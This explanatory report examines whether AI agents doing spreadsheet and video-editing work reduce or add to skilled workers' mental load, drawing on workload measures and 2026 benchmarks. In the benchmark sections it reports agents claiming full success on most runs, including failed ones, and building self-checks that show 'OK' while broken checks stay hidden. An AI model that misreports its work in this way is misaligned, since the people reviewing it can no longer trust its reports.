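# Do AI agents that do spreadsheet and video-editing work lighten or add to the mental load of skilled workers?

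## What is cognitive burden, and how is it measured?

Cognitive burden is the mental effort a job demands. Engineers and psychologists began to study it closely in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly in aviation, where automation was taking over part of the pilot's work. The subject is now relevant to desk work too, because AI systems can carry out whole tasks that skilled people used to do by hand.

A financial analyst who needs a company forecast might give an AI agent a paragraph of instructions and three annual reports, and later open a finished workbook with linked sheets, formulas and a summary page. A video editor might give a similar agent six hours of interviews and get back a colour-corrected four-minute cut. The analyst has not typed a formula and the editor has not trimmed a clip, but both still have to decide whether the result is right, fix it if it isn't, and answer for it afterwards.

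Adobe, which makes the editing program Premiere, presents this as relief. In TechRadar's *Will Adobe's AI agents cause the death of creativity?*, the journalist Eric Hal Schwartz writes that the company casts the creator as director and the agent as crew. Adobe's Anton Knoblach made a more modest case to Pennington in *Premiere's new AI tools, explained by Adobe*, saying that AI helps with the workflow while editors keep making the creative decisions. Schwartz finds it appealing to hand over the mind-numbing parts, but he worries about how long it will be before creative teams mostly check the machine's work instead of making their own, if a marketing department can get campaigns that are 85% ready within minutes. He thought that was more than a year off. Beier (2026) reported in *Adobe MAX 2026* that by November 2026 Adobe was previewing editable agent workflows at its MAX conference.

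Neither Adobe nor Schwartz measured effort, and both were talking about creative software, though their dispute largely applies to spreadsheet work too. Their claims are compatible, because an agent can remove three dull hours of sorting footage and add one hard hour of checking its work. Whether the editor is better off depends on how one measures mental load.

### What the agent does and what the person keeps

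In this report, an agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a job of many steps, from an instruction to a finished product. A button that trims silences from a recording does one step, so it isn't an agent. In partial automation, the system does most steps and a person does or checks the rest.

Automation can be partial to different degrees. A summary of aviation research by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, gives five levels that Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995. At the first level, the human does everything. At the second, the system suggests while the human decides and acts. At the third, the system decides but needs the human's agreement. At the fourth, it decides and acts unless the human vetoes it. At the fifth, the human does nothing. An analyst who must approve a workbook before it goes to a client is at about the third level. If the workbook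 goes out at five o'clock unless she objects, she is at the fourth, and she may well look at it less closely.

The standard framework, set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each function to any degree, from not at all to fully. For the editor, acquiring information means importing and logging the footage, analysing it means working out which takes are usable, deciding means choosing the clips and their order, and implementing means making the cuts on the timeline. For the analyst, the equivalents are roughly pulling figures from the reports, calculating margins and growth rates, settling the assumptions, and building the sheets.

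Most of what people call drudgery is acquisition and implementation, while Schwartz's complaint is about decision. Older tools tended to take over one function at a time, but an agent that delivers a finished cut has performed all four, so the editor sees the result without having watched the footage. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can place new coordination demands on the operator.

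Those demands are easier to see if one follows a job through its five steps:

- **Brief.** The person tells the agent what to make. This means putting into words things they would otherwise simply have done, such as the forecast period, the house style, or the client's dislike of fast cuts.
- **Run.** The agent works, and the person waits or turns to something else.
- **Review.** The person inspects the product before anyone uses it.
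- **Repair.** The person corrects the faults that review has found, by hand or with a new instruction. The corrected product then needs at least some review again.
- **Sign-off.** The person accepts the product and takes responsibility for it.

Demonstrations mostly show the agent doing the task, but the editor's review begins when the agent hands over its work. In assessing the Adobe previews, Beier concluded that the test in production is this handover, not the demo.

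### Effort per hour, hours, and fatigue

Workload has no settled definition. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a critical review for researchers in human–computer interaction, cite a count of 68 definitions in the literature. Hart and Staveland, the psychologists who built the field's main questionnaire, give a useful one in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*. They define workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. It depends on the task, the circumstances and the person's skills and perceptions, so the same workbook can be demanding for one analyst and easy for another.

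Cognitive burden, as the term is used here, has three parts: how hard each hour is, how many hours the job takes, and the fatigue it leaves. Babaei and colleagues describe a scheme by Xie and Salvendy that makes the relation between the first two exact. Imagine a curve of mental effort over the course of a job. Its highest point is the peak workload. The area under it is the accumulated workload, and that area divided by the time is the average workload, or intensity:

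accumulated workload = average workload × time

Time saved is a poor guide to effort saved unless the intensity of the work is also known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst takes four hours to build a workbook by hand, at 40 units of effort an hour, for a total of 160. With an agent, she spends an hour and a half on briefing, review and repair, at 70 units an hour because nearly all of it is close reading and judgment, for a total of 105. Her time falls by more than 60% but her effort by only about a third. If the workbook is messy and she needs two and a half hours, the total is 175, so she saves an hour and a half but spends more effort than she would by hand. The effort is equal when the work with the agent takes about two hours and seventeen minutes.

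Checking an AI agent's work may be more demanding than it looks. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, cites research on vigilance tasks, in which a person watches for rare events. These tasks look undemanding, but boredom can make their workload extremely high. Reviewing a video cut is more active than watching a radar screen, so the finding may apply only in part.

The most common measure, NASA's questionnaire, leaves out fatigue, one of the three parts of burden. Hart and Staveland's raters seem to have regarded fatigue as a different phenomenon from workload, and NASA's researchers dropped it as irrelevant. That was reasonable for rating a flight manoeuvre, but fatigue is arguably the part that matters most by the end of a working week.

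### Where the load comes from

Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller developed to study how people learn, explains why two jobs of the same length can feel so different. People can hold only a little in working memory, the short-term store they think with. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, summarise the theory's two main kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the matter itself. Extraneous load comes from the way somebody has presented it. (Sweller later folded a third kind, germane load, into the account of intrinsic load.)

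A forecast in which revenue, hiring and debt all depend on one another has a high intrinsic load, even in a neat spreadsheet. Unlabelled tabs and numbers typed over formulas add extraneous load. An agent can affect both. If the agent produces a tidy workbook with its assumptions in one place, the reviewer has less to hold in mind, but if the workbook is sprawling, she has to work out a structure she would already know if she had built it herself.

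Cognitive load theory comes from education and the idea of workload from engineering, and Babaei and colleagues object to researchers who treat the terms as interchangeable. The theory is most useful here for asking where the effort comes from, though it doesn't provide a numerical measure of that effort.

### The NASA-TLX

Researchers usually measure cognitive burden with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in during or after a task. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed it over three years and more than 40 experiments, according to NASA's manual. NASA's current web page describes it as the "gold standard" for measuring subjective workload. Kuo and colleagues report that 522 papers at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, used it between 2006 and 2024.

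A person marks a rating from 0 to 100 on each of six scales, which are lines divided into 20 equal intervals. The person then looks at all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale is picked, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. The ratings and weights below are an invented example for an analyst who has just reviewed an agent's workbook.

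| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, remembering and searching the task took | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the pace created | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | How successful the person was, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
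| Effort | How hard the person had to work to do that well | 55 | 4 | 220 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged the person felt | 60 | 3 | 180 |

The products add up to 860, so the weighted score is about 57. Many researchers skip the weighting and take a plain average, known as the Raw TLX, which is 43 here. Physical demand lowers this average, since a desk job has almost none.

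Researchers have long disagreed about whether the weights are worth the trouble. Hart reviewed 29 studies that compared the two versions and found the raw version more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick". Babaei and colleagues favor the raw version. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) defend the weights in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*. They had people do a short chart-reading task and rate it. Among the seven who filled in the full version, the weighted score was 65 and the raw score 52. The full version took a median of 156 seconds, against 81 for the short one, and people found it more frustrating. Only 20 people finished the study, which is too few to settle the question, but the results show that readers need to know which version produced a score before comparing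 it with another.

### What critics say of it

The most fundamental objection is that the questionnaire may not measure a single thing. If workload were one quantity, different measures of it ought to rise and fall together. In an experiment, Babaei and colleagues found little evidence that the TLX and a newer questionnaire agreed, or that either was sensitive to the differences interface researchers care about. Matthews et al. (2019) suggest that workload ratings may reflect how people see themselves and be only loosely related to how they process the task.

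Other critics object to the index's mathematics. A score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60, because ratings appear to follow an S-shaped curve. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) concludes that the index has no mathematical meaning. In practice, even people doing nothing don't score zero. Babaei and colleagues mention two groups who only waited and averaged 12.0 and 14.8. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires, rates the index at 38% on a checklist for how to build a scale.

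Hart concedes some of this. Ratings shift with whatever the person did just before, and she knows of no "redline", a score above which workload is too high. Hart and Staveland also note that people can rate only what they remember of a task, although the NASA manual reports that in two simulations delayed ratings closely matched immediate ones. Work done with an agent may be harder to rate from memory than a simulated flight, because a worker can brief the agent in the morning and review its work after lunch.

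The performance scale treats success as a sign of low workload, but a person can keep quality up by working harder. When an agent built the workbook, it is also unclear whose success the analyst is rating.

These are good reasons to distrust a TLX score on its own, or a claim that some tool cuts workload by 20%. They apply less to comparisons where the same people do the same kind of job with and without an agent. Hart and Staveland found that raters disagreed widely about absolute values but were quite consistent about which tasks were heavier, so the direction of a difference is more trustworthy than its size.

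### Other measures, and what they miss

Researchers can also measure burden without asking people about it. The simplest measures are time and errors. Time doesn't capture how hard someone is working, and in delegated work it is ambiguous because it may or may not include the time the agent spends running. Error counts can stay low while effort rises. Counting errors also requires a right answer to compare against, which is hard to define for a video edit.

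Another method gives the person a second task, such as pressing a key when a tone sounds, and treats slow responses as a sign that the main task is using up their attention. But Kuo and colleagues note that the second task can itself add to the load. Measuring physiological signals, such as pupil size, heart activity and brain waves, doesn't interrupt the work or depend on memory. But researchers disagree about which signals are reliable, and the equipment is rare outside laboratories.

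A low score on any of these measures can also be a bad sign, because reviewers can save effort by checking the agent's work less than its reliability warrants (complacency) or by accepting its output over their own judgment (automation bias).

### One job and a whole week

Nearly all these methods measure one task at a time, but making each task easier does not guarantee a lower total load over a week. In the earlier example, the analyst's load was 160 units when she did a workbook by hand and 105 with an agent. If she still does one workbook a day, she is better off. If her employer notices that each one now takes her only an hour and a half and gives her three a day, the workbooks take four and a half hours and her daily load rises to 315 units, nearly twice what it was by hand.

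Agents also change the mix of work in a person's day. Building a workbook by hand includes stretches of formatting and copying that are dull but undemanding, and these may work as a kind of rest. An agent takes over those stretches first, leaving the worker to brief the agent and judge its output, perhaps on several jobs at once. Two reviews that are both visual compete for the same attention. To measure how this affects workers by the end of a week, researchers have to follow them for a week, collecting fatigue surveys and records of hours as well as task ratings.

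## How much of a spreadsheet or video-editing job do agents finish, and what do they leave to people?

Agents given a spreadsheet or video-editing job now almost always return a complete file, but on demanding jobs a professional could use only a minority of those files without repair. In tests from autumn 2026, the best spreadsheet agent met that standard on about one job in six, and the best video agent on about one in four. Most of the other files also look finished, so the work they leave to people depends on what the faults are and how easy they are to see.

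### How a spreadsheet agent works

Some spreadsheet agents, such as Anthropic's Claude for Excel, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Excel and Google's Gemini in Sheets, work inside the spreadsheet program. General assistants such as Claude Cowork and ChatGPT return a workbook as a file, and coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can build one too. Each product combines a language model with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands.

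In all of them, the agent works in a loop. The model chooses a step, carries it out with a tool and reads the result before choosing the next. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these steps into inspecting, implementing and verifying. The agent inspects a workbook with commands that list its sheets and print cells and formulas. It then writes and runs short programs that fill in values, formulas and formatting, often hundreds of cells at a time. Afterwards it reads back the cells it changed and corrects the problems it notices. When it stops, it delivers the file, usually with a message describing the work.

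An agent that loads a workbook into the data tables programmers normally use can miss things a person would see at a glance. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, note that this method keeps the values but drops the formats, comments and drawings. For example, a red cell that means "cancelled" becomes an ordinary number.

Zhu and colleagues traced most failures of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model they tested, to inspecting too little and changing the wrong cells. In one banking workbook, the model had to fill in six groups of empty cells. It used textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by the number of shares for book value per share, without first working out how the workbook was laid out. The formulas were right in general but pointed to the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the cells were correct.

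### Building a workbook from scratch

In many earlier tests, agents answered questions about a finished workbook or repaired part of one. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had agents build complete financial models. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks in areas such as company valuation, budgeting and debt schedules. For each task, the agent gets a workbook that holds only instructions, assumptions, any supporting data and a list of questions to answer with the finished model. It also gets house rules like those a firm gives its staff. The researchers estimate that the hardest task would take a modeller with at least three years' experience 33 hours.

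To pass, a workbook must answer every question correctly and break no more than eight of the other criteria, with tighter limits on the more important ones. Over a hundred criteria apply to each task, such as stating units, keeping assumptions in one place and writing formulas a colleague can follow. An AI judge graded most of the criteria. It agreed with human experts on 96.4% of sampled verdicts but missed about 11% of the real violations, so the pass rates are, if anything, too high.

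The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, passed 16% of the tasks, and many weaker agents passed none. At Astra's pass rate, an analyst would have to repair about five workbooks in six, although OpenAI describes the model as "handling the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment".

Some of those repairs would be small, because a workbook can fail on layout alone. But even the most accurate agent got every answer right in only 59% of its workbooks on tasks of medium difficulty or above, and in 45% on the hardest tasks. When the underlying model was the same, the choice of commercial product made little difference to these figures but a large difference to the overall pass rate. So the product seems to affect presentation more than accuracy.

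Poeltl and colleagues reviewed every attempt with a wrong answer and traced 44% of them to misread instructions. One agent, for example, paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. Another 28% came from a lack of professional judgment, as when an agent repaid debt only out of cash and left an available credit line unused. Technical failures, such as blank answer cells or formulas that produced errors, accounted for 15%. Mistakes in carrying out clear instructions made up 11%, including a loan model with 45 quarterly payments instead of 46. In the remaining 2%, the agent let an implausible result stand. One let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the market look about 50 times too large.

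The mix of errors changes as agents get better. Misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the faulty attempts among the Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52% among the weaker agents. The stronger agents made far fewer mistakes in building the workbook, which usually show up as an error message or an empty cell. A misread instruction produces formulas that run without errors but calculate the wrong thing. An analyst can find that mistake only by comparing the workbook with the instructions, and can spot poor judgment only if she knows what an experienced modeller would have done.

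### How one early error spreads

One of the harder tasks, called DayMonthYear, shows why a small mistake can do a lot of damage. The agent has to forecast a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement for each of the 3,653 days in a ten-year period. It then has to estimate what the company is worth and answer 130 questions. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that the job takes a person about nine hours. They stress that no single requirement is hard, but meeting all of them at once is.

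Suppose that a cost averages $100 a day but that the company pays it only from Monday to Friday. Each weekday has to carry the weekend's share as well, so the right charge is 7/5 of $100, or $140, which makes $700 a week. An agent that charges $100 on each weekday books only $500. Nothing looks odd, since the average is $100 and each entry is $100. But the forecast is now missing $200 of cost every week:

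$200 × 522 weeks ≈ $104,000

By the last day, the company's cash is too high by about that much, before tax and interest. The monthly and yearly totals are also wrong because they add up the daily figures, and so is the valuation, which is based on the monthly cash flows.

A standard balance check, which tests whether what the company owns equals what it owes plus its owners' equity, would not catch the weekday error. The error raises profit and cash by the same amount, so the balance sheet balances on all 3,653 days. If the agent had instead deducted a $100 expense from profit but not from cash, the balance sheet would be $100 out on that day and every later one, and the check would flag it.

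Other mistakes in this task are just as hard to notice. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. An agent that divides the yearly $36,500 by twelve gets $3,041.67 for both months, but the yearly total is still right. Excel's standard function for valuing future cash flows gives a value as of 31 December 2026, but the task requires one as of 20 July 2027, 201 days later. An agent that doesn't adjust for those days still gets a figure that looks reasonable.

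The valuation is also circular. To convert future cash into today's money, the agent needs a discount rate, here the average return that shareholders and lenders require, weighted by how much of the company each group finances. Those weights depend on the value of the shares, which is part of what the agent is trying to calculate. The usual solution is to guess that value and recalculate until the result matches the value used to produce it. If the agent guesses $60 million, gets $80 million and stops, its discount rate is inconsistent with its valuation. Because of this circularity, the missing weekday cost affects the valuation twice, through the cash flows and through the discount rate.

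Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly. Its workbook still failed because the agent had hard-coded the dates and ten-year horizon, and the calculations broke when key inputs changed substantially. Seven agents reported the share capital balance, $933.6 million, when asked for the cash flow from share capital, $26.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT for Excel built the daily balance sheet incorrectly and got cash wrong by about $47 million. Kimi K3 made the job smaller by modelling 120 months instead of 3,653 days.

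### Faults that look like finished work

Even when an agent's answers are right, its workbook can be hard for other people to use. On the harder tasks, agents tended to pack their logic into long nested formulas. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the predecessor of the benchmark above, gives the example of a company's total expenses. An agent can calculate the total in a single cell, or it can show the interest and the other components in their own rows. Both methods give the same number, but a manager who doubts it can trace it only if the components are visible. Unclear workbooks were also a problem before agents. Poeltl and colleagues recall that in 2008 a junior associate's unclear spreadsheet led Barclays to buy 179 Lehman Brothers assets by accident.

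Some agents leave out the formulas. In one trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, a Claude agent calculated the results elsewhere and pasted them in as fixed numbers. The numbers were correct, but nobody could trace where they came from or change an assumption and see the results update. Yen and colleagues found this especially in the Excel add-ins, which produced worse workbooks than Claude's web version. In another workbook, an agent added up the wrong quarters but happened to get the expected figure because the quarterly values were so close together. Checking only the answer would not have revealed the error.

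Agents also add checks of their own, and these can be misleading. In one task, Astra forecast a figure as the average of the past five years and then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always does. A more serious problem turned up in dozens of workbooks from several agents, where a summary cell could show "OK" while some of the checks beneath it were broken. Grok 4.6's version used this formula:

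`IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30, "FAIL")=0, "OK", "FAIL")`

The summary formula counts the checks that show FAIL and shows OK if there are none. But a check that depends on a broken calculation shows an Excel error such as #VALUE! instead of FAIL, so the formula skips it and the summary stays at OK.

Omissions differ from other errors because they don't show on the page. Garre and colleagues at Surge AI, which builds tests for AI models, collected 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each with the workbook or data file it refers to. The agents had to answer questions about the files, not build anything. In 39 of the tasks, a correct answer had to include every item in a set and nothing else. The best of 20 model configurations, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in 38.3% of its attempts, and the median score was 19.3%.

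In one of these tasks, a property professional asked for a table of tenancies with discounts about to end or break clauses the tenant could use. The agent listed six of the nine, all correctly. The other three qualified only through a break clause, and the break clauses were on a separate tab, where a filter hid one of them. In a medical data file, GPT-6 Astra found three of the eight codes for housebound patients and gave the right value for each. In another workbook, it reported that the file didn't show who handled a pending certification, although another tab did. A reviewer who checked each line of the first two answers would find no mistakes. To find the omissions, she would have to search the file again herself, which is most of the job she had delegated.

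### How a video agent works

Adobe is adding agents to its video-editing programs, some media companies are building their own, and general coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code can also edit footage. For *Timeline-Bench*, Gupta, Arora and Tankala (2026) kept fairly detailed logs of what 16 agents did on 56 editing jobs.

A coding agent reads the brief and extracts still frames from the footage, often arranged in grids called contact sheets. It gets the speech as a transcript and the sound as measurements of loudness. It plans the edit from these, then writes code that trims and joins the clips, adds music and titles, and produces a finished video. It checks frames from that video and fixes the problems it finds. The agent never watches the footage as an editor does, so it has to infer movement, timing and tone of voice from pictures and text.

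Coding agents used 54% of their actions to examine the source material, 17% to check their own video and 9% to build it. They produced their first version between 72% and 90% of the way through the run, which left little of the run for recutting. The typical run took 16 to 61 minutes, depending on the agent, though the limit was five hours.

An agent can also edit on a timeline, as a human editor does. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra operate the editing program DaVinci Resolve by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. It completed 2 of the 56 jobs to the required standard, compared with 12 when it worked through code. It couldn't hear the footage, and it missed 41.5% of the spoken lines the briefs required. It sometimes left in material that any editor would remove, such as the director calling "Action!".

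Nath, Ferres and colleagues (2026) took the text-based approach further at the media group Bertelsmann. *Unified Agentic Video Editing Across Levels of Complexity and Creativity* describes their agents, which worked from transcripts and written descriptions of each episode, scene and shot. Choosing a preview clip took two calls to a language model. For a cinematic trailer, the researchers gave the agent a goal and a set of editing tools and let it choose its own steps. The agent took 24 steps and made 52 calls to other software, and the trailers ran two to three minutes with over 100 clips on average. Editors at the company responded well, but the researchers did not measure their views systematically, and the trial covered only five episodes of one series.

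### What editors thought of the agents' cuts

The jobs in Timeline-Bench ranged from dialogue scenes to product advertisements. One was to cut a sixty-second commercial from about four hours of raw footage. To complete a job, an agent had to pass tests of file format, basic content, the explicit requirements of the brief, and quality. The quality test compared the agent's cut with a professional's finished cut of the same material. Three AI models scored the two cuts, and Gupta and colleagues set the pass mark using the judgments of 43 video editors.

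The highest-scoring agent, Astra in Codex with some written editing advice, completed 15 of the 56 jobs (26.8%), while the average agent completed 14.0%. Each agent tried each job only once, so the leading agents' scores are too close to rank. Editors also compared agents' cuts with the reference edits without knowing which was which. They preferred the reference in 83.5% of 2,582 judgments, preferred the agent's cut in 11.1%, and had no preference in the rest.

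The agents mostly followed the brief. Of the 771 runs that fell short, 562 passed every test except the one for quality. When editors explained why they preferred the reference edit, they praised something about it in 95% of their notes, most often its polish, shot selection or graphics, and criticized the agent's cut in only 44%. The agents changed shots about 28% less often than the professionals and held their longest static shot one and a half times as long. An editor who receives such a cut may have a competent assembly that is a bit slow and plain throughout, with no list of specific faults to fix.

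Checking their own work didn't help the agents much with pacing, story or the choice of shots. Nearly all of them checked, but only 5.5% of the problems they reported fixing were of these kinds, compared with 66% of the editors' notes. The agents looked for black frames and audio glitches, which they could detect.

In 93% of runs, the agent's final message claimed full success. The figure was 95.5% among cuts that failed at least one test, so an editor can learn almost nothing from the message. Only 14% of all runs succeeded, so even if every successful run ended with such a claim, only about 15% of the claims would be true. An agent that has met the written brief may reasonably report success, and 687 of the 896 runs passed everything but the quality test. But the editor also needs to know whether the cut is good.

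Individual editors agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, and 31 of the 43 had no more than three years' experience. Gupta and colleagues found the results reliable for comparing agents but not for judging a single edited video. These limits don't account for a preference of 83.5% to 11.1%.

### What strict pass rates say about ordinary jobs

The researchers deliberately chose hard jobs, so a pass rate of 16% doesn't mean that an agent fails at 84% of an analyst's work. The professionals who wrote the tasks for Garre and colleagues started from work in which AI models had already failed them, and about half of the tasks in MBABench-2.0 are in its two hardest groups.

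Agents do much better on easier spreadsheet work. The top agents largely solved the easy tasks in MBABench-2.0, and the best score on its predecessor was 92.4 out of 100 for easy tasks but 72.6 for medium-hard ones. For *SpreadsheetBench*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues gathered 912 Excel forum questions, which are closer to everyday requests. Google reports that Gemini in Sheets gets 70.48% of them right, close to the level of a human expert. Sigurðarson (2026) reports in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* that an agent from the software company GRID scored 91.25% on a checked set of 400.

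The strict rules also don't show how much of each product is right, so the table compares a looser measure with the strict one for the same work. The spreadsheet rows are for the best model Zhu and colleagues tested, and the last row is for the best video agent.

| Job | Looser measure | Strict measure |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 92% of the required cells right | 53% of workbooks entirely right |
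| Completing a financial model | 90% of the required cells right | 34% of workbooks entirely right |
| Finding and fixing errors in a workbook | 50% of the required cells right | 12% of workbooks entirely right |
| Editing a video | 93% of cuts pass every test but quality | 27% of cuts pass every test |

The financial models that failed were still about 84% right on average. But these models needed over 1,100 changes each, so a failed one of average size would contain roughly 180 wrong cells. These errors may all come from one or two early mistakes, as in DayMonthYear, or from many separate ones, and the percentage doesn't show which.

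An analyst can't send a client a valuation that is 90% right, so the strict measure is the relevant one for sign-off. The looser measure matters more when deciding whether to use an agent at all, because a good draft may be worth repairing, depending on how long its faults take to find.

Most of these tests also lack a human score for comparison, and a person would surely break some of the hundred-odd formatting rules too. *AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, because it had experts do the same video tasks as the agents. The experts averaged 0.95 out of 1 on turning long videos into short ones, while the best agent averaged 0.30. On choosing clips to match a storyboard, the experts scored 0.81 and the best agent 0.38. The models are from the first half of 2026, so the gap has probably narrowed, but the experts' scores show that the tasks were feasible.

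In video editing, unlike in spreadsheet work, routine jobs were among the hardest for agents. They did worst on short vertical videos of the kind companies post on social media, where editors preferred the agent's cut or had no preference in 6.8% of judgments. These videos run for less than a minute, but they depend on graphics, captions and quick cutting, which are the agents' weakest points. Agents did best, at 28.7%, on narrative scenes from Cinestudy, a site that offers editing exercises.

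In other ways the tests make agents look more capable than they would be at work. The spreadsheet researchers revised their instructions to remove ambiguity, whereas a manager's request may leave out much of what she wants. On the other hand, the agents could not ask questions or revise their work after feedback, while a person at work can send a draft back with a comment.

Newer models score higher. On the GDP.xlsx tasks, Claude Sonnet went from 16.9% to 29.1% between versions 5 and 5.5, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB* leaderboards, which cover longer professional assignments, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 42.5% in finance in November 2026. In tax, the best model passed only 10.8% of attempts. The best score in SpreadsheetBench 2, 34.89%, dates from March 2026 and is likely out of date. At this pace, any single pass rate is useful for a few months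 at most. Misreading and poor judgment may persist longer, since they made up a larger share of the errors among the stronger agents.

### What is left to the analyst and the editor

In both spreadsheet work and video editing, agents take over the long middle part of the job, when a person would otherwise type formulas or sort and trim clips. The work they leave to people differs between the two.

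The work left to the analyst is mostly finding errors. A wrong figure in a workbook has a correct value, but discovering that it is wrong may mean going back to the instructions, searching the source files for rows the agent missed and testing whether the checks work. The repair can then be tiny. In the weekday example, she changes $100 to $140 and the whole ten-year model updates, provided the agent used live formulas. If it pasted in fixed numbers or tied the model to particular dates, she may have to rebuild part of it.

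The video editor has an easier time spotting problems, at least at first. The typical reference edit in Timeline-Bench lasted about a minute, and she can watch a cut that long several times. The agent's cut will usually be the right length and include the lines the client asked for. Her work is to repair it throughout by tightening the pace, choosing better shots, and redoing the graphics and sound. These decisions depend on one another, because shortening a shot shifts everything after it against the music and narration. If the agent delivers only a rendered video, with no editable timeline, she has to reconstruct the edit before she can change it.

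Nath and colleagues expect editors to spend less time searching through footage and more time setting the creative direction. That may happen, but the cuts in Timeline-Bench would still need a lot of finishing by hand. As with the missing tenancies, the editor can't tell from a cut whether the agent passed over a better take. To find out, she has to go back to the raw footage, which runs to four hours for the brand commercial.

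## When does reviewing an agent's work take less effort than doing the job?

Handing a long job to an agent usually saves hours, even if most of its attempts need repair. The saving disappears if a failed attempt means starting again, or if checking the result means going back through all the source material. Mental effort is harder to save than time, because the remaining hours are mostly close reading and judgment.

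### Counting the hours

Delegating a job saves a person time when

briefing + review + (chance of failure × cost of repair) < doing the job

Every term is in hours of the person's time. The agent's running time doesn't count, on the assumption that the person can do something else meanwhile. A failure is a product with a fault that someone has to fix before sign-off.

Poeltl and colleagues estimate that DayMonthYear, a daily ten-year forecast, would take a person about nine hours. As an illustration, an analyst might spend half an hour briefing the agent and two hours reviewing its workbook. If a failed workbook is so tangled that she has to rebuild it, she also spends the full nine hours doing that. She spends 2.5 hours on briefing and review every time, and saves nine hours only when the agent succeeds, so it has to succeed more than 2.5 ÷ 9, or about 28%, of the time to save her time overall.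 At 16%, the best pass rate in MBABench-2.0, she would spend about ten hours on average, one more than by hand.

Now suppose she can repair a failed workbook in three hours. At 16% success, the average total is

0.5 + 2 + (0.84 × 3) ≈ 5 hours

That saves her four hours. Even if the agent failed every time, she would spend 5.5 hours, which is still less than doing the job herself. On this job, the success rate affects whether she saves time only if a repair takes more than 6.5 hours.

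Faster review may also save her more time than a more reliable agent would. If repairs take three hours, raising the agent's success rate by ten percentage points saves 18 minutes per workbook, while cutting review time by a quarter saves 30.

She can also stop a review early. If obvious faults let her reject a bad workbook after half an hour, the break-even success rate in the rebuild case drops from 28% to about 13%. But the stronger agents mostly make mistakes that aren't obvious, so early rejection probably becomes rarer as agents improve.

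### From hours to effort

The analyst's effort also depends on how demanding each hour is, and an hour of review may be more taxing than an hour of building. The table keeps the 16% success rate, and its last column gives the break-even point. If the average hour with the agent is that many times as taxing as an hour of building, she saves no effort.

| Case (illustrative) | Hours with the agent | Break-even point |
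|---|---|---|
| She rebuilds failed workbooks from scratch | 10.1 | 0.9 |
| Repair takes three hours | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Repair takes three hours, then an hour of second review | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| Review takes four hours and repair three | 7.0 | 1.3 |

In the earlier example of the analyst's four-hour workbook, an hour with the agent was 1.75 times as demanding as an hour by hand. At that ratio, the agent saves her four hours in the second case but reduces her total effort by only about 2%.

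The figure of 1.8 assumes that all five hours are equally taxing, but repair may feel much like building, since it is the same kind of work. If only the two hours of review are harder, they would have to be about three times as taxing as building to cancel the saving. Review could therefore be much more taxing than building and the agent would still lighten the load, though researchers have to measure the actual multiple.

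### Errors that slip through

The comparison so far assumes that review finds every fault. Suppose the analyst instead catches nine in ten faulty workbooks. Out of 100 workbooks, 84 are faulty, and she finds about 76 of them. She approves the other eight along with the 16 sound ones, so a third of the workbooks she approves are faulty.

Each missed fault takes time later, when somebody has to correct the forecast and explain it to the client. Before counting that time, the delegated workbook still saves a little over four hours on average, but one workbook in twelve now carries a hidden fault. If such a fault takes more than about 50 hours to put right, delegation loses time overall. The worker would also have made some mistakes by hand, however. If 3% of her own workbooks would have carried a similar hidden fault, the threshold rises to nearly 80 hours.

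This also gives a rough rule for how long to review. If a missed fault leads to 50 hours of extra work, another hour of checking is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of missing one by more than two percentage points. A draft for a colleague needs less review than a valuation that a client will rely on.

### What OpenAI's figures show

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared the time it takes to do realistic jobs with the time it takes to review an AI model's work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the models' products with a human expert's without knowing which was which. For 220 of these tasks, the experts estimated that the work took them 404 minutes on average, and other professionals checked the estimates. Reviewing a model's product took 109 minutes, as recorded by the researchers'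 software.

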